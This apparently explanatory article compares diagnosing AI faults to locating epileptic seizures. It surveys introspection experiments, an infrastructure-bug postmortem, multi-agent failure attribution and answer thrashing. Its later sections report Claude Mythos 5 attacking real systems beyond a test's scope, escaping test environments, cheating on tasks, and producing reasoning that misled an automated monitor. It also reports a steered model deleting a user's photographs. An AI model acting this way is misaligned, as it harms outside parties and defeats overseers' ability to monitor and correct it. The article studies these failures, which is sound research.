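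The Llama researchers used a test in which a general push towards "yes" would not help the model. They gave it ten numbered sentences, injected a vector at one of them, and asked which one it was. The model chose the right sentence up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. It could also say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83 per cent accuracy. Both results required an injection in the early layers, and beyond about layer 10 the model did no better than chance.

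Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested disturbances that carry no meaning. While a model read one of two sentences, they either set random entries in its activations to zero (dropout) or added random noise. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models identified which sentence had been disturbed at least about 80 per cent of the time, and most reached a perfect score.

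Two Qwen models could also partly distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B to choose between "masking" and "jitter", synonyms for dropout and noise, and it chose "jitter" in up to 86.7 per cent of the trials with noise. Unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", did not produce the same pattern. This is a little like a patient distinguishing tingling from pain. But the researchers applied both disturbances at every layer in this test, so the answers could not indicate which part of the network they had disturbed.

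Picking out the disturbed sentence may also be easier than it sounds. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* describes a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, trained to identify which of nine sentences had been disturbed. In a network with random weights, it was right 37 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Even an untrained network can therefore carry a trace of the disturbance forward to the point where the answer begins. Models still have to learn to use that trace. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the probe was already 98 per cent accurate while the model's own answers were at chance.

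In all these tests, a correct answer gives a position in the text, not a location inside the model. A model that picks sentence 4 has identified the sentence it was processing when the disturbance occurred. Similarly, a patient who remembers that a seizure began during the weather forecast can tell a doctor when it started but not where in the brain.

### Training models to report injections

A detection rate of 20 per cent is low for a diagnostic test, but training can raise it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 other concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of the injections, up from 7.9 per cent before training, and correctly named the concept in 71.2 per cent. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3 per cent. None of the seven reported an injection when there was none.

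Fonseca Rivera and Africa made all their training vectors by one method. Their trained Gemma model also detected vectors made by other methods if these pointed in much the same direction, but it detected at most 9 per cent of those that pointed in other directions. It had learned to recognise a particular family of disturbances, and a real fault might not belong to that family.

Training also lowered Gemma's score on a set of school arithmetic problems from 82.8 to 13 per cent, and made all five models that the researchers checked easier to steer into giving wrong answers. Training a faulty model to describe its fault might therefore introduce new faults.

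### Strange prompts and unreported states

In Lindsey's test, the model's internal state was unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was unusual, without detecting the injection itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated these two abilities by adding trials without an injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

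Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and few false alarms, but they often reported an injection on the new trials too. When Singh and colleagues added a third answer, that the text was responsible, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's models, and they think training could probably teach models to distinguish an injection from an effect of the text.

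Whether an ability to notice anything unusual counts as introspection depends partly on the definition. Under any definition, the confusion is a serious problem for diagnosis, because one of the first things an engineer would want to know is whether the fault is in the model or in what it has read, and these reports could not show which.

A model can also notice a disturbance but misidentify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect that a concept had been injected without reliably identifying it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". An engineer who believed such a guess would look for the fault in the wrong place.

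Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability to detect interventions in eight open models. For two of them, Ferrara ran 11,216 pairs of trials, one with an intervention and one without, and the answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Ferrara also tested three models by altering different kinds of component, including attention heads and points in the residual stream, at six depths. The result was the same for every kind and depth.

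The models nevertheless contained the information. In the two Ferrara examined most closely, a probe detected the intervention with 95.8 and 75 per cent accuracy at the layer where it happened, and without error in later layers. One model always answered that nothing had changed, but it gave lower confidence in that answer when Ferrara had intervened.

Differences in method may partly explain the conflict with the more positive results. Ferrara's tests of different components started at layer 8, and the Llama model in *Detecting the Disturbance* could find the disturbed sentence only when the injection was at an earlier layer. Ferrara also required answers in a fixed format, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a rigid format suppressed detection in one of the two models tested.

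In November, Ferrara tried a disturbance with obvious effects on behaviour, described in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026). Earlier researchers had found a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes descriptions of pain from those of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. It is disputed whether the direction represents a state of the model or merely a topic. Ferrara added the direction to Qwen2.5-32B and gave the model a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. The model deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 per cent with a sadness direction.

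Ferrara injected the pain direction during ordinary tasks and then asked the same model what had changed. Pain was one of the options, but the model named it in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the direction active during the question made little difference. At about the strength the earlier researchers had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of trials. Yet a probe of the activity just before the report could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly, and two smaller models learned to report the pain without error after a little extra training.

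When a seizure changes what a patient does but the patient is unaware of it, doctors rely on what other people saw. An engineer investigating the deleted photographs would have to do the same.

### What produces the reports

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection in Gemma3-27B to two groups of features. Gate features are active by default and push the model towards answering "no". Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, each respond to disturbances in particular directions and help to suppress the gates. If they suppress the gates enough, the model can answer "yes". Returning the main gates to their normal activity during an injection reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

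Before its training as a chatbot, Gemma raised false alarms in 42.3 per cent of trials and could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. In OLMo, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training, the ability to detect injections appeared with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. But some of what chatbots learn also suppresses correct reports. When the researchers removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial of a disturbance may therefore partly reflect how it has learned to talk about itself.

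Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates, so a "yes" gives little information about what triggered it. Naming the concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model can detect an injection without identifying it. Some disturbances also go undetected because they don't suppress the gates enough. The model detected "trees" in 97 per cent of trials and "monuments" in none. Similarly, electrical current in some parts of the cortex produces nothing that a patient can feel.

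*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division among attention heads in three smaller models. The models had to say which of ten marked tokens had received an injection, or answer "none". A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether a model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which. When the researchers redirected the later heads' attention to another token, the models most often named that token. A fault in those later heads could therefore make a model report the wrong position, just as a seizure that affects language or memory can make a patient's account of it unreliable.

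Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that the vectors for different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction over the later layers of their trained Gemma model, and the model used that direction to detect injections. They found no small group of heads that the model needed for detection. The shared direction, too, merges many different disturbances into one signal.

### From a report to a component

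For a model's report to work as an aura does, its content has to depend on which component is disturbed:

P(report | A disturbed) ≠ P(report | B disturbed).

The difference also has to be large enough to help with a single case. None of these experiments shows such a difference between layers, weight matrices, attention heads or neurons. The models' reports varied with the concept, the sentence and, in two Qwen models, the kind of random disturbance. Ferrara's August study comes closest to testing this, because it altered several kinds of component and included questions about where the change was and what kind of thing had changed. But the models could not detect the changes, so there is little reason to trust their answers about location.

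There is slight evidence that the depth of a disturbance affects how a model reports it. When Lindsey injected a concept into later layers, the model sometimes recognised it only after starting to write about it. In one answer it mentioned "my typical amphitheaters", broke off, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. If this happened consistently, delayed recognition would be some evidence of a disturbance in a late layer. Lindsey did not test whether it could be used to locate disturbances.

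Learned features are a partial exception. A concept vector is a direction in the residual stream, as a feature often is, so a model that correctly names "dust" has in a sense identified which feature is too active. This is the closest match to an aura in these experiments. The model reports dust because the injected vector represents dust, much as a patient sees flashing lights because the seizure activity is in tissue that handles vision.

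Even then, the engineer would know only which concept was too active, not what had activated it. In epilepsy terms, the report would identify the equivalent of the symptomatogenic zone, while the part to repair might be in an earlier layer. Many faults may also not correspond to any concept the model could name. If an error scrambled some of a model's weights, for instance, there might be no word for the resulting pattern of activity.

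Researchers could test this question directly by applying the same kind of disturbance to one component at a time, asking the model open questions about what it noticed, and training a classifier to identify the component from the answers. Roll and colleagues did much the same with outward symptoms, and their classifiers were only slightly better than guessing. The test would need a control that Ferrara used, in which the model sees its altered text without the disturbance. Otherwise, the reports might contain only what an engineer could learn by reading the output.

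Engineers can also examine a model's activity directly, and in Ferrara's experiments this revealed far more than asking the model did. But Ferrara's probes were trained on labelled examples of the disturbance, which an engineer facing an unfamiliar fault would not have.

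## Real failures that were traced to a cause

In most of the experiments so far, researchers caused the fault themselves and knew where it was. Engineers whose product misbehaves have to start from the symptom, as a neurologist does. How well they can locate the fault from the symptom depends partly on how separate the system's parts are.

### Thai characters in English answers

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Some complaints were vague, but others described specific faults. A few people who wrote in English may have seen Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and some got code with obvious syntax errors.

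Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, explains that the company at first had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Engineers found three bugs, all in the software and servers that run the model.

| Bug | Began | Effect | Cause |
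|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors | A misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips |
| Lost tokens | Late August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the options | A hidden bug in the compiler, the program that prepares code for those chips |

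The stray characters were the most useful symptom. A Thai word in an English answer means the system chose a token that should have been extremely improbable. Either the network calculated bad probabilities, or the software that turns probabilities into a choice mishandled good ones. An engineer could have worked this out from the symptom alone and searched in the right area, because the cause was a speed optimisation that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear.

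But the compiler bug also affected the choice of tokens, on the same type of chip and at almost the same time. To tell the two faults apart, an engineer would need to know which models and servers had produced the bad answers, and when. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 produced corrupted output from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 did so until 2 September, but only on Anthropic's own service. Other companies' platforms ran the same models without this problem, which is good evidence that the weights were sound. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

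Misrouting had no such distinctive symptom. It initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4, and a small calculation shows why this was hard to notice. Suppose that 5 per cent of normal answers lead to a complaint, compared with 20 per cent of misrouted ones. The overall complaint rate would be

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 20% ≈ 5.1%,

which is barely above normal. On 29 August a routine change to the way the system shared out work sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went astray. With the same invented complaint rates, the total would then rise to 7.4 per cent.

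Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with what seemed an ordinary change. That connection would have only partly explained the problem, because the fault already existed and the change made it more common. The system also tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so some people got several poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

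A workaround had hidden the compiler bug for months. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that the system occasionally dropped the most probable token. They later traced that problem to two parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision and so could identify different tokens as the most probable. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

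This fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and later found complaints about Opus 3 that matched it. Engineers could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there too as a precaution.

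Anthropic's routine tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Above all, three faults were causing different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so together the complaints looked like random deterioration. Doctors face the same difficulty when one patient has several types of seizure. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, which should make that symptom much quicker to recognise.

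### Which agent made the mistake

Many AI systems now consist of several agents, each a language model with its own role and tools. Although the agents are separate, they are harder to diagnose than servers because each works from what the others have written.

Suppose a team has to find a company's revenue for 2023. A planner assigns the task, a searcher opens the report for the wrong year at step 12, and a writer puts the wrong figure into the answer at step 40. The mistake appears in the writer's text, although the writer copied the figure correctly.

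Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run from its log. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest critical error that causes the failure, which in this example occurs at step 12. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) scores methods on agent accuracy, the share of failed runs in which the method names the right agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it names the right step. It also has a more lenient version of step accuracy that accepts answers within a fixed number of steps of the right one. This is reasonable, since an engineer who opens the log at step 13 will probably notice what went wrong at step 12.

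When a system of several AI agents fails, engineers have a complete log, as if a surgeon had electrodes everywhere in the brain. But it is hard to tell which of the logged mistakes caused the failure, because agents correct some of each other's errors, and a serious error may look harmless until many steps later.

Researchers often test methods for locating errors on Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it contains 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system called Magentic-One. Human experts labelled each log in several rounds until they agreed. The simplest methods give a language model the whole log at once, show it one step at a time, or have it repeatedly choose which half of the log contains the error.

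*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), from October, presents a method called EMFA that models how an error spreads from step to step. It had the best step accuracy of the methods compared on both parts of Who&When. For every method, though, step accuracy was well below agent accuracy. The paper's figures for one configuration, in which a language model screens the log directly, illustrate the gap:

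| Part of Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system (58 logs) | 53.45% | 18.97% |
| Generated teams (126 logs) | 42.06% | 29.35% |

On the hand-built system, an engineer relying on this configuration would start at the wrong step about four times in five. Longer logs usually make the task harder because they can put more distance between the error and its consequences.

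*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that scores are low partly because benchmarks like Who&When accept only one answer, when a failure often has several valid causes. In the revenue example, the planner might have left out the year, and the writer might not have checked the report's date. Correcting any of these errors could have saved the run. The paper recommends collecting diagnoses from several models and comparing them.

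A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids some of the dispute over labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's 12,326 failed runs were collected by inserting one controlled error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping those that then failed. The inserted error certainly made the difference between success and failure in each case, even if another agent could have caught it. But inserted errors, like deliberate damage to a language model, cannot be used to estimate base rates. *BLADE* (2026) therefore tests its method on both natural failures and inserted ones, and removes any information that would reveal where an inserted error is.

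An engineer who suspects a particular step can correct the error there and rerun the task from that point. If the searcher opens the right report at step 12 and the team then gets the right figure, the diagnosis has passed a direct test. An engineer who had only the wrong figure could have traced the error no further than the writer, or concluded only that somebody had used the wrong year.

### Answer thrashing

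Inside a single model there is no log of messages between parts. The model's written reasoning sometimes serves as a partial substitute, and it does so in an odd failure that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls answer thrashing. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model.)

During training, Opus 4.6 was asked to find the area of a triangle. It worked out the correct answer, 24 square centimetres, but wrote 48. It noticed the mistake, corrected it, and wrote 48 again. After several more attempts it wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and suggested that a demon had possessed it. It then derived 24 once more but gave 48 as its final answer.

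This resembles an aura in one respect, because the model commented on its own fault while the fault was happening. But, as in the concept injection tests, a model's comment on text it has already written is not evidence that it detected anything inside itself. The comment described the symptom accurately, since the model did keep writing a number it had not derived, but the demon did not help explain the cause.

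Anthropic traced the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and a program rewards the answers that match a stored solution. The stored solution to this problem was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48 while its reasoning still led to 24. Opus 4.6 often thrashed on problems whose stored solutions had this kind of error, but Anthropic did not see such distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use.

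Two tools supported the explanation. An attribution graph, which traces an output back through the features that contributed to it, linked the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. Researchers also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. When they applied it to a word in the problem, it described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

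Other features were related to emotion. In many cases of thrashing, a feature for panic and anxiety was active, as was one for apologetic remarks about slips such as typing errors. A frustration feature was active in some cases, and also when the model was stuck on a hard problem without thrashing, such as an integral that kept reducing to I = I.

Were any of these features the source of the fault? The order of events gives some guidance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, averages internal activity over 40 examples of thrashing. Patterns for stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. Patterns for calm and contentment did the opposite. Since the emotional patterns rose as the wrong answer appeared, they were probably a reaction to it. The "say 48"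 feature was active before the model had written anything, and its content matches the error. The most likely sequence is

wrong stored solution → memorised answer → "say 48" feature → the model writes 48 → panic and frustration features.

The attribution graph makes the middle of this sequence plausible. An engineer could test it by suppressing the "say 48" feature and checking whether the model then writes 24. Even if it did, the feature would be only the immediate cause. Suppressing it might fix this one problem, but correcting the stored solution before training would prevent the conflict.

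The panic feature would also be a poor guide for an engineer trying to find cases of thrashing. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5 per cent of Opus 4.6's training episodes, including many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress. Thrashing was much rarer. It occurred in roughly 0.01 per cent of Mythos Preview's transcripts, about 70 per cent less often than in Opus 4.6's training, which implies a rate of about 0.03 per cent for Opus 4.6. Even if the panic feature was active in every case of thrashing,

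P(thrashing | panic feature) ≈ 0.03 / 0.5 = 6%.

This estimate is rough because it combines approximate figures from two system cards, but it suggests that at least nine in ten episodes with an active panic feature involved something else.

The same card revised the explanation of what in training causes thrashing. Mythos Preview also thrashed over things with no stored solution, such as variable names in code. Anthropic now thinks memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing, and that a wrongly marked answer is only one way for a model to memorise the wrong thing.

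The symptom was unusually informative. The model gave a wrong answer after a correct derivation, so an engineer could infer that the fault affected the step from one to the other. The model also made the same mistake every time, which suggests a memorised answer rather than a random slip. It would then be natural to check the training data for that problem. An engineer could not tell from the symptom which features carried the memorised answer, or whether memorisation was at fault in a new case.

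Emotional features can also respond to a fault outside the model. In one task that Anthropic describes, the program Mythos Preview needed to run commands returned no output. The model tried 847 times, with increasingly strange workarounds. A pattern for frustration peaked as the first commands failed, and one for desperation built up gradually. The desperation was a useful sign of a problem, but an engineer who treated it as the fault would have missed the broken program. Anthropic has sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find badly designed training tasks. In some cases, desperation also rose shortly before the model cheated on a task, so a reaction to one problem may contribute to the next.

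### Unauthorised actions in 2026

The hardest failures to trace involved long sequences of decisions. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models continued the exercise on other people's systems.

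On 30 July the company described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures. Its evidence was the models' written reasoning, which regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. By the company's account, the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise.

Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. It acknowledged that what the models wrote did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. Several experiments had changed its view, most of them with Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident.

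In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but something about the longer run had biased its interpretation.

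Researchers also edited what the model had just seen and restarted the run from various points, much as they edit internal activity in causal tracing. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to write that they might be real, but did not clearly change what it did. An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, although in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

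A reminder to stay within the limits of the task made the model stop immediately in 90 per cent of restarts when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects that the model's continued activity gave it a kind of momentum, which may also have influenced how it read new evidence.

Mythos 5's answers to questions about its actions were also unreliable. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers normally and in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note. Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences. In its reasoning for 234 actions, the model called the environment simulated. For 44 of those actions, the tool's output described the model recognising something real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's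 output can include made-up details.

The written reasoning also misled an automatic monitor. It flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when the researchers left only the actions and their results. The reasoning was part of the fault, so the monitor did better without it, whereas a neurologist would rarely diagnose better by ignoring the patient's account.

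Anthropic and its earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), name causes of several kinds:

| Kind of cause | What Anthropic named |
|---|---|
| Setting | An internet connection left open by mistake, and instructions that wrongly ruled one out |
| Trait | Biased reasoning, and recklessness in pursuit of a task |
| Training | Tasks that rewarded cheating, and too little training in respecting limits |
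| Component | None |

The setting is the best established of these causes and the easiest to repair. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. But a mistaken connection cannot fully explain this kind of behaviour, because a similar case occurred without one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

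A trait is a less satisfactory kind of cause, because identifying one does not show an engineer what to change. "Recklessness" may also be just a name for a set of reckless actions, as a syndrome is a name for a set of symptoms. It is more useful if it predicts what the model will do elsewhere, and there is some evidence that it does. Anthropic built simulated tasks that could not be completed within the rules. In a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models. On other kinds of programming task, it tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59 per cent of runs.

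That leaves training, where the evidence is mixed. In August Anthropic reported that it had deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, most or all of which a model could solve by cheating. In simulations, this model behaved worse than the company's released models and would break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Flawed training can therefore produce this type of behaviour, but the September investigation found no definitive root cause for these incidents. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared during Mythos 5's training. If the training were rewarding them, one would expect them to become more common as it went on, but they did not.

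The most direct experiment compared the released Mythos 5 with another model trained from the same point midway through training. The other model received more training on tasks that gave a reward only for respecting a limit, for example by admitting that a task was impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other about 2.8. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly over concerns that they made the model lazy. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

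This experiment shows that a change in training can reduce the fault. But as with edits to facts inside a model, the change can work without reversing the original cause. The extra training might have taught the model to suppress a tendency that came from somewhere else.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases with little effect on the outside world. It groups them by what the model did, such as working around a restriction to reach protected data or submitting a form it should have left alone. These groups describe symptoms, so cases in the same group could have different causes.

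*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how such investigations have changed the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, built by breaking them into understandable components. Over the past year it has moved towards research that can help with safety now or within about 18 months, including tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes and detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning.

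Lindsey attributes the change mainly to urgency, so it does not mean the team has found components useless for diagnosis. The team is still doing basic research, some of it at other levels of description. But investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation influenced the decision, and a list of attention heads would not directly show either. Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators may therefore have less text to work from and more need to examine the model's internal activity.
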